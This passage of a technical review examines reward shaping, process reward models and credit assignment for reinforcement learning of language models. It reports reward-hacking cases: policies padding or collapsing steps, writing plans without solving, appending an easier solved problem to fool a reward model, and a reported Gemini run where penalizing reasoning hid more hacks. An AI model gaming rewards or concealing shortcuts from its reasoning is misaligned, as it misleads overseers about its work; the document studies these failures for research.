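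Training methods that use the intermediate rewards at each step have a related limit. Shaping changes the average reward by a constant, which has no gradient, so it does not change the true policy gradient. It can make estimates of that gradient less noisy, but it cannot move a policy towards a solution that the policy never finds, because such a solution contributes nothing to the gradient.

Shaping earned its reputation as a cure for rare rewards with a different family of algorithms, Q-learning and its relatives. These store an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding shaping to such a learner produces the same updates as basing its initial estimates on the potential instead. Because the estimates also determine which actions it chooses, a good potential leads it to promising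 states before it has earned any reward. A language model trained with a policy gradient samples from its own probabilities, so the potential doesn't directly influence what it tries in this way.

### The value function as a potential

A token cannot affect what came before it, so training methods often credit it only with the rewards that arrive from its own step onwards. With shaping, those rewards add up to

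$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

because the remaining payments telescope to $-\Phi(s_t)$. This is the REINFORCE update with the potential as its baseline. Like any baseline that does not depend on the token chosen, it leaves the average update unchanged. If the potential is the value function $V$, the credit is $R - V(s_t)$, the same quantity that PPO uses when $\lambda = 1$.

A method can also credit each token with its own payment alone. If the potential is the true value, this credit is

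$$r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = A(s_t, a_t)$$

which is exactly the advantage. Suppose the potentials in the table above are true values. Adding the outcome reward to the last payment gives the right solution credits of +0.2, +0.3 and +0.1, and the wrong one −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1. VinePPO estimates these differences by sampling fresh continuations.

A bad potential has very different effects under the two ways of giving credit. Suppose the potential is 0.1 for every line written so far, whether or not the line is any good. If a token receives credit for everything that follows, the intermediate rewards only shift the baseline. If it receives only its own reward, every new line adds 0.1 and ending a 20-line answer brings a penalty of 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, so the policy would learn to keep writing.

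Ng and colleagues suggested that potentials should approximate the best possible value function, because this would leave the learner very little to work out. In one test task, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid before going to a goal. They estimated the value from the number of flags collected and the number of steps the whole trip should take. Reasoning tasks offer no similar way to estimate value. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for proofs, which rises along a correct proof and collapses at the first error. Since nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof, the paper treats this potential as a model of good credit assignment and claims no guarantee.

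### How small payments can take over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how the guarantee can fail in practice. Wang trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household tasks. At each step, the agent also predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. It received 10 for completing the task.

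These intermediate rewards nearly meet the theorem's condition. They telescope, so they can change a rollout's total reward by at most 0.1. They don't meet the condition exactly because the score depends on the agent's own predictions and may not be zero at the end of the rollout.

All the ALFWorld runs that kept these rewards with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34% after 25 training steps and had fallen to zero by step 85. By then the model predicted these features perfectly and used all 50 of its allowed actions. Wang named the result after the dark room problem, an old puzzle about why an agent that acts to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

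Wang traces the collapse to how the software compared rewards. It treated every action as a separate sample instead of first adding up the rewards in each rollout. A group of four rollouts that run for 50 steps each therefore gave up to 200 samples to compare. If all four rollouts fail, their rewards differ only because of the shaping rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of these tiny numbers.

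Suppose one action in such a group receives a reward of 0.1 and the other 199 receive nothing. The mean is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the rewarded action has an advantage of about +14. Cutting the reward to 0.01 shrinks the mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantage is still about +14. Wang tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time, with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

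| 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld | Success rate near the end of training |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, which supports Wang's explanation. The last two rows show that the prediction reward didn't help even once it was harmless. These figures are averages over a few small evaluations, so differences of two or three points mean little. Wang also replaced the prediction rewards with random ones of the same variance. That run fell to 23.4% but did not collapse, so amplified noise alone does damage, but complete collapse required a reward that the agent could learn to control.

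The telescoping sum could not protect these runs because the software never computed it. Each action was credited with its own intermediate reward, which is correct only when the potential is the value function. Prediction accuracy is a poor indicator of the chance of finishing a household task. Without the division, this error was too small to matter next to a reward of 10. Once a policy had collapsed, removing the division did not restore it.

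*TACO* (2026), a paper on tool use that shares its name with Lou and colleagues' method, also defines its intermediate reward as a difference in potential. It presents the theorem as a reason to think the design is sound, not as a guarantee, because it uses the reward with GRPO's normalization and only approximates the value of a state.

### Bonuses that change the goal

Many intermediate rewards do not have the form of a potential difference at all. Suppose a designer pays 0.1 for each step that a checker approves and 1 for a right answer. A wrong solution with 15 approved steps then beats a right one with three:

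| Solution | Approved steps | Total if it keeps the bonuses | Total if the bonuses form a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Right | 3 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1 |

If GRPO compares only these two rollouts, the wrong one gets an advantage of +1 and the right one gets −1. This can happen even if the checker makes no mistakes, since each of the 15 steps may be true but irrelevant. In the last column, the potential is 0.1 times the number of approved steps so far, and it returns to zero when the solution ends.

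*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favor longer rollouts or delay the ending. A bonus given only once per milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which rollout scores highest. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for a type of action can change which policy is best. Their system controls an agent by choosing among operations such as retrieving, checking, revising and submitting. A reward for checking would favor checks that the task does not need. They therefore reward only the quality of the final result, so checking becomes more common only if it appears in better runs.

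This kind of bonus is easy to add to web tasks because they have obvious stages, such as opening a page, filling in the fields of a form, reaching a review page and submitting. Verma writes that if each stage is rewarded separately, the agent learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits. Verma presents this as a known pattern and gives no figures for it. If filling in a field earned 0.1 each time and submission earned 1, an agent with 50 actions could earn 5 points without submitting. A potential of 0.1 for each field that currently holds the right value would remove the incentive. Filling in the same field twice would earn nothing extra, and clearing it would lose the reward earned by filling it.

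Verma did observe a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward was a weighted sum of correctness and several side goals, including support from the retrieved text, low cost and few redundant searches. The side scores improved while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the total reward looked healthy throughout. The remedy was to make the side rewards depend on correctness:

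$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot (\text{side rewards})$$

Here $F_1$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlap with the reference answer's, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. A completely wrong answer keeps none of the side rewards, a half-right answer keeps 31%, and a perfect one keeps 73%.

This gate stops the agent from collecting bonuses for failures, but it also removes all guidance when every rollout fails. Verma therefore recommends it only for models that already succeed some of the time. Before that, the agent should still lose points for invalid actions and loops, and it may earn points for progress that a program can confirm in the state of the page, such as entering a correct value in a form field rather than just clicking on it. Because these early rewards differ between failed rollouts, the policy can learn from them, but the theorem's guarantee does not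 apply to them.

### Dividing one score among the tokens

A designer can split the final score into parts and give each part as a reward at the step that earned it, rather than inventing new rewards. The total reward for each rollout stays the same, so the goal doesn't change.

SeqGAN (Yu et al., 2016) trained a text generator to produce text that a second network, trained to distinguish generated text from real text, would classify as real. The second network could score only complete sequences, so SeqGAN scored each token by completing the sequence several times from that point and averaging the results. VinePPO later estimated values in much the same way, but SeqGAN used the average itself as the token's credit, without subtracting the value of the state before it. A token in a sequence that was already good therefore got high credit whether or not it helped.

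In the same year, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a translation model with an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each possible next word. Their final reward was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They also calculated BLEU for every unfinished translation and rewarded each word with the change in score it caused. If the scores after three words were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25, the rewards were +0.1, +0.2 and −0.05, which add up to the final score of 0.25. This is potential-based shaping with the partial score as the potential, and they cited the 1999 theorem to justify it.

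Unlike BLEU, most rewards cannot score an unfinished answer. RUDDER, a 2018 method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions so far. The reward for each action is the resulting change in the prediction. If an agent picks up a key that will open a door much later, the prediction should jump when it picks up the key, so the agent is rewarded then. RUDDER learned much faster than older methods on artificial tasks with long delays and improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards.

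For text, such a network does the same job as PPO's value network and has the same difficulty with small differences between neighboring states. RED (Li et al., 2024) applies the existing reward model to every partial answer and rewards each token with the change in score, so it doesn't need to train another network. This adds little computation because a left-to-right reward model can produce all these scores in one pass.

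Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, objects that reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for fragments are unreliable. A fragment may score badly only because it stops mid-sentence. As long as each token is credited with all the rewards that follow it, these errors change how noisy training is but not its goal.

Chan and colleagues (2024) score only the complete answer, then divide that score among its tokens. They use the attention weights from a reward model based on the transformer, the standard design for language models. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. Each token's reward is the final score multiplied by its weight. The model has already computed the weights, so the method adds almost no computation. Chan and colleagues reported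 faster and more stable training on tasks that included summarization and dialogue. However, because attention weights are never negative, even the worst sentence in an answer with a positive score receives a positive reward.

SCAR (Cao et al., 2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. It adds the parts of an answer one at a time, records how much each part changes the score, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

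Take an answer with three segments: the solution (A), an explanation (B) and an insult (C). Suppose that the reward model gives these scores to the possible combinations:

| Nothing | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The three segments have six possible orders:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
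|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| A, C, B | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| B, A, C | +7 | +1 | −2 |
| B, C, A | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +4.5 | +2.5 | −1 |

The averages add up to 6, the score of the whole answer. If the segments appear in the order A, B, C, RED assigns them the first row's rewards of +4, +4 and −2. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would assign +3, +1.8 and +1.2, so the insult would receive a positive reward.

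The Shapley value divides the score fairly among segments, but it can misplace credit when a policy writes from left to right. After the policy has written A and B, the score is 8, and adding the insult lowers it to 6. The insult's Shapley value is only −1, though, because the other point is taken from A's share, which falls from 5.5 to 4.5. A was already written by then, so part of the penalty falls on tokens that did not cause it. The total is still correct, so the best policy does not change. But if a token's credit includes only the rewards from its own step onwards, the update is no longer correct on average, because the shares of earlier tokens depend on later ones. Attention weights have the same problem, while RED's first row gives the insult the full −2.

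Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because every combination of segments must be scored. Three segments have 8 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than $10^{30}$. SCAR therefore groups the tokens of longer texts into phrases or sentences and approximates the values, but it still needs many extra reward-model scores for each answer. Most of the combinations it scores have segments missing, so Zhang's objection to scoring fragments seems to apply to SCAR too.

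Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on controlling sentiment, summarizing text and following instructions. They reported that it learned faster and reached higher final rewards than both ordinary training and the attention method. However, a higher reward from the same reward model is weak evidence of better answers. Dividing a score more precisely shows which words the reward model responded to, but these can be the wrong words. Zhang's survey of credit assignment similarly treats credit from learned scorers as a prediction until someone has checked it with restarts.

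### Partial credit for near misses

Splitting a score into intermediate rewards doesn't help when every rollout earns zero, because all the parts are zero too. To learn from failures alone, a policy needs a reward that scores some failures higher than others, and such a reward changes the objective the policy is trained to maximize.

In the film quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, edit distance helped a model that rarely produced the quotation but held back models that had practiced it. The target text had 68 characters and no punctuation, so "you're" appeared as "youre". Suppose the score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by 68. An answer that is perfect except for the apostrophe scores 0.985. In a group of eight with two exact answers, four with the apostrophe and two poor answers that score 0.2, GRPO would assign these advantages:

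| Answer | Advantage with edit distance | Advantage with exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.61 | +1.73 |
| Extra apostrophe | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| Poor | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Rewarding edit distance separates the poor answers from the rest, which a model needs early in training. But it reinforces answers with the apostrophe almost as strongly as the exact answer, and twice as many rollouts contain the apostrophe as match exactly. The training pressure to drop the apostrophe grows only after the poor answers disappear from the group and stop inflating the standard deviation. Sun and colleagues avoided this conflict by rewarding the fraction of tests passed only during a warm-up, then rewarding only a full pass.

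Partial credit does not necessarily make cheating more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared partial and all-or-nothing test scores on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests. Differences in final reward hacking were negligible, and performance was slightly better with partial credit.

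## Rewarding the steps of a solution

A process reward scores an intermediate step of a solution, whereas partial credit for near misses scores the finished output. A process reward model is a network trained to give these step scores. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 12, a verifier returns a single 0. A perfect process reward would score the first 11 steps as correct and the twelfth as incorrect. The policy could then learn something even from a group in which every answer is wrong, but this requires a reliable way to judge single steps.

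### Where step labels come from

At first, people judged the steps. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step feedback with answer feedback on school maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of correct answers, but step feedback mattered for the reasoning. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of solutions with a correct answer, down from 14.0% in earlier work. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels that covers only 12,000 problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely used dataset of its kind.

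Math-Shepherd, from the same year, replaces the human labelers with restarts like VinePPO's. It labels each step with the share of completions from that point that reach the right answer (or with 1 if any of them does), and a network learns to predict these labels. Unlike VinePPO, Math-Shepherd computes the labels only once, which takes much less compute, but the scores do not adjust as the policy changes.

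This kind of label measures how promising a step is, which may differ from whether the step is correct. A mistake that the model usually notices and fixes gets a high score. If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight completions from a correct first step will fail.

ProcessBench tests how well a model finds the first error in 3,400 solutions that human experts have marked. A network trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 31.5 out of 100 on it, and one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, though the two also started from different base models. Rahman and colleagues reached 67.5 without human labels or reference answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the results. Showing the checking model the right answer gave a slightly lower score,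 66.4. They attribute the drop to the checker approving flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in those that did not.

PRIME, published in 2025, needs no step labels at all. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy and gives each token the reward

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that these rewards add up to a high score for answers that a verifier accepts and a low score for those it rejects. A token to which $\pi_\phi$ gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3 then earns $0.69\beta$. The training data constrain only the total for each answer, so the division among tokens is whatever the network happens to learn. PRIME also keeps updating $\pi_\phi$ on new rollouts, which means that it still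 needs a verifier.

### Choosing answers and training a policy

Developers can use a process reward model's scores to choose the best of many finished answers, or as rewards in training. Much of the early evidence concerns the first use. Lightman and colleagues used a fixed model to generate 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems. Choosing among the solutions by step scores solved 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when a model trained on outcomes did the scoring and 70% by majority vote.

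In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network on PRM800K to score solution steps, then used it both to choose among answers and to provide training rewards. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when they used the sum of the network's step scores as the training reward, training collapsed after 25 steps. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

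Selection can only pick from answers that the policy already generates, but training changes the policy and makes every answer that the scoring network scores too highly more probable, including kinds of answer absent from that network's training data.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. According to the paper, general reasoning has no clear division into steps. Judging an intermediate step was also hard, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. The third reason given is that a learned step judge inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered these models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

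### How much data outcome feedback needs

DeepSeek's objections are practical, and they leave open whether outcome rewards make learning harder in principle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this for a learner with $n$ recorded solutions of $H$ steps each. With process feedback, every step comes with its reward. With outcome feedback, the learner sees only the total. Their method searches a set of candidate step-reward functions for the one whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted average reward of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

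$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward function, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The coverage $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes the action in that state to how often the recorded policy did. For a given error, $n$ grows as $H^3$, so solutions twice as long need at most about eight times as much data. In this sense, outcome feedback is no harder than process feedback, up to polynomial factors in length.

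The result rests on these assumptions:

- The solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy.
- The outcome is the sum of fixed step rewards. Each depends only on the current state and action and lies between 0 and 1, and so does the total.
- The true step-reward function is among the candidates.
- The data cover every step that $\pi$ might take, so $C(\pi)$ is not too large. To guarantee a good final policy, the simplest version needs this for every policy the algorithm could return. A more cautious version needs it only for the best policy.
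- The algorithm that receives the filled-in rewards finds a nearly optimal policy for them, and the best policy is among those it considers.

The proof that totals are enough relies on different solutions passing through the same state. In a single solution, a fitted function could overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, and the total would still match. But if several beginnings lead to a state and several endings follow it, an overrated beginning will sometimes be followed by an ending without the opposite error, and the total will be wrong. Errors go undetected only if all the beginnings have the same error and all the endings offset it, and in that case they are harmless.

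The coverage assumption is the hardest to meet in text. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, while the best policy always takes the first option. If the state consists only of the step number, the best policy takes no action more than twice as often as the recorded one, so $C = 2$. For whole solutions the ratio is $2^{20}$, about a million, but the theorem shows that the smaller ratio is enough. In text, the state contains everything written so far, so two solutions with different first tokens never reach the same state, and the ratio at the last step is again about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole solutions in token-level language models.

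Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that long reasoning falls outside the theorem for this reason. In Emadi's model, each later step makes a good beginning harder to distinguish from a bad one, and the signal from step $t$ shrinks to $\eta^{H-t}$ by the final step $H$. With $\eta = 0.85$, only 0.03% is left after 50 steps, and the number of samples needed to judge an early step grows exponentially. Sampling more rollouts in parallel helps little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives at most as much information as ten independent ones. The model's assumption that later steps weaken the signal fails when a false premise in the first line goes uncorrected, because it will spoil the answer however many steps follow.

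*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares how much recorded data a learner needs with outcome labels and with step labels. For a task of $H$ steps, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions with outcome labels and $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step labels. (The paper lets the total reward grow up to $H$, so these exponents are not directly comparable with the earlier bound.) For a task of 100 steps, outcome labels would require roughly 100 times as many solutions. In the paper's hardest case, a fixed chain with two actions at each step, the learner has nothing to discover about the environment, so the extra solutions are needed only because many step rewards are compressed into one number.

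Learning from outcomes alone takes far more solutions if every step must be right for the solution to succeed, so that the outcome is the product of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ solutions, where $H$ is the number of steps. For example, a random attempt to open a lock with 20 two-position switches succeeds about once in a million tries, and a failure does not show which switches are wrong. If each switch had a light showing whether it was set correctly, one attempt would reveal the whole code. Step labels provide the same information as the lights, so they completely remove the rare-reward problem in this case.

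Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process feedback in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, but developers have to use those algorithms. GRPO does not fit a step-reward function to past outcomes. It also samples new rollouts as the policy changes, a setting that Jia and colleagues leave to future work. A polynomial factor can also be enormous, since $H^3$ is a million for 100 steps. Finally, the theorems compare outcome labels with true step rewards, whereas a process reward model supplies only estimates of those rewards.

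### Why raw values can mislead

Math-Shepherd's labels approximate $Q$, the expected reward after a step. Jia and colleagues show that using $Q$ values as step rewards can change which policy is best, even if the values are exact. Using advantages instead leaves the best policy unchanged.

Their counterexample has two steps. An agent first takes road B or road C, neither of which earns anything, and then chooses between two options. The options earn 1 and 0 on road B, and 2/3 and 1/2 on road C. The values come from a reference policy that takes road B and always picks the worse option, so it would earn 0 after road B and 1/2 after road C.

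| Route | True reward | Sum of raw values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Raw values make road C look best because they count the 1/2 available there twice, and the agent scores a third of a point less as a result. Advantages subtract what the agent could already expect. Their sum averages $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$ for any reference policy $\mu$, and since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.

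Using raw values as rewards also favors long solutions. On an easy problem where the chance of success stays at 0.9, each additional step would add 0.9 to the total reward, whereas rewarding the step's advantage would add 0.

A safe reward may still not help the model learn. Prakash and Buvanesh's first prover never succeeded, so its advantages were all zero. The guarantee for learned advantages also requires accurate estimates in every state that any policy might reach, and the possible loss grows with the number of steps.

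### How policies exploit step rewards

In the runs that collapsed after 25 training steps, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues show a wrong solution of nine steps, in which the first three only set out what to do. The network gave these planning steps high scores. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, so the three received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. The other six, which contained the work and its mistakes, all received negative credit. Training therefore made planning more likely and calculation less likely.

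Adding up step scores also suits reasoning badly for a more general reason. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time would average 99 points, but, as Emadi notes, only 37% of its solutions would contain no error. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Let $w$ be that step in a solution of $n$ steps. The credit for step $t$ is then

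$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Here is how the two rules treat a short solution with a sign error:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| 2. Outline a method | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3. Correct calculation | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 4. Sign error | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
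| 5. Final answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum rewards the opening of a failed solution and penalizes the correct calculation. The minimum gives every step up to the error the same credit, much as a verifier would, and leaves out the steps after it. It also keeps credit within the range of a single score, however many steps there are. PURE's software uses a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$, with $T = 0.1$. In this example, the sign error gets 99.3% of the weight.

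With the minimum, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. Around step 270, the verifier's scores, which the researchers recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply while the process rewards kept rising. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the network, which reads from left to right and so gives a harmless first step the same score whether or not anything follows it. The minimum may also have contributed, since adding a step can never raise it. In the example above, stopping after the outline would give a minimum of +0.8, higher than that of a complete and correct solution whose weakest step scores +0.6. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed in this way. Adding a verifier's reward for a tenth of the problems prevented the failure.

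Policies also exploited the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward that gave 60% of the weight to their model's final verdict and 40% to the share of steps it marked correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small ones. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. If one step is wrong in both versions, the extra steps raise the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4% and the reward by only 0.011. But when all the rollouts in a group get the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies such small differences.

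The opposite also happened when Rahman and colleagues tested an existing scheme. Policies trained with it put the entire solution into one step. The scheme gives each correct step in a solution of $K$ steps a reward of $1/K$, then subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group contains two flawless solutions, one with a single step rewarded 1 and the other with ten steps rewarded 0.1 each. The average over the 11 steps is 0.18. After subtraction, the single step has +0.82, while the ten steps total 1 − 1.82 = −0.82. PURE produced the same behavior when Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average at every step. They prevented it by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length, which is the same for every answer.

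Rahman and colleagues saw the fastest failure when they used no step scores and rewarded only their model's final verdict on the whole solution. The policy attempted the problem, then added a different problem that it could solve and solved that. The reward model gave full marks based on the added solution. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell nearly to zero. Format rules that allowed only one answer and no text after it stopped this.

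Training can collapse even when a verifier checks the answers. Another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which used both kinds of reward and doubled the process rewards, collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, long, repetitive answers had always been wrong. At step 361, some with the right result began to pass the verifier, and the process reward model did not penalize them either. The policy learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving such answers a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. This result is consistent with the researchers' explanation but does not confirm it, since no version of the run removed the repetitive answers completely.

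### Comparisons with a plain verifier

Once these failures are under control, process rewards can match a verifier and sometimes beat it. Cheng and colleagues report these averages over five mathematics tests, using PURE's minimum rule for the process rewards:

| Base model | Before training | Verifier only | Process rewards only | Process rewards, plus a verifier on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
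| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with process rewards also took only about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500. However, the combined method's result, the best in the table, depends heavily on AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. That method solved 33 of them, while each of the others solved 24 with the same base model. Without AMC23, the combined method's lead over the verifier alone shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. The researchers also report results from the best saved version of each run, which favors runs that improve quickly and fail later.

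Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their own process reward model and averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from a verifier with access to the right answers. The gap is about as large when each problem gets 16 attempts, so it does not come from a few lucky answers. The reward was again only the final verdict, with the format rules in place, so it arrived once per solution, like the verifier's. The advantage may come from rejecting right answers with bad reasoning, or from the reward model's larger size (14 billion parameters). A version of the reward model that judged each step without first writing an explanation did no better than the verifier over 16 attempts.

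They also tried using the step judgments directly, in a method called Selective Advantage that keeps positive credit only for steps marked correct and negative credit only for steps marked wrong. It averaged 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the verifier. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led the policy to pad its solutions, and the model judging the steps then missed most of the errors in them.

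Feedback on steps is more useful when the right outcome is easy to guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and name the better one. With only two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. Among correct choices, the explanation was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

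Wang and colleagues therefore reward a judge for making the same main criticisms as a human reviewer, but give it 0 if it chose the wrong answer. This produced more accurate judges than rewarding the choice alone, but it requires human criticism for comparison. On 49 hand-labeled examples, GPT-5 mini recognized sound explanations 86% of the time when it could compare them with a human's, but only 49% of the time when it could not.

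### Penalizing the written reasoning

Rewards for intermediate text can change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are a form of reward hacking, such as making a test pass without solving the task.

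*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

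If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the penalty would have hidden far more shortcuts than it prevented. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Process reward models usually score reasoning for correctness, not for admissions of cheating, so the result may not apply to them directly. But training with them still influences that reasoning, so developers who read it to find out what a model is doing have reason to be cautious about rewarding it.

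### Feedback from a teacher model

A stronger language model can give feedback on every token without any step labels. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a rollout and a fixed teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token in the same context. The signal for a token is

$$\log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is −2.30. A token with a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.4 under the teacher gets +1.39.

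Scoring each token against a teacher model avoids several of the problems above. Every token gets its own signal, so the policy can still learn when all the rollouts in a group fail. The method doesn't require a verifier or a way to divide solutions into steps. It is also harder to exploit than a learned score. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, the total signal is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, which is at most zero and reaches zero only when the policy matches the teacher. The policy therefore cannot achieve a positive average total by padding solutions with extra steps.

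Verma turned to this method after training runs on software repair stayed stable but taught the model nothing. Verma says Alibaba's Qwen team used it to reach a frontier mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning would take. This saving depends on having a teacher that already has the skill.

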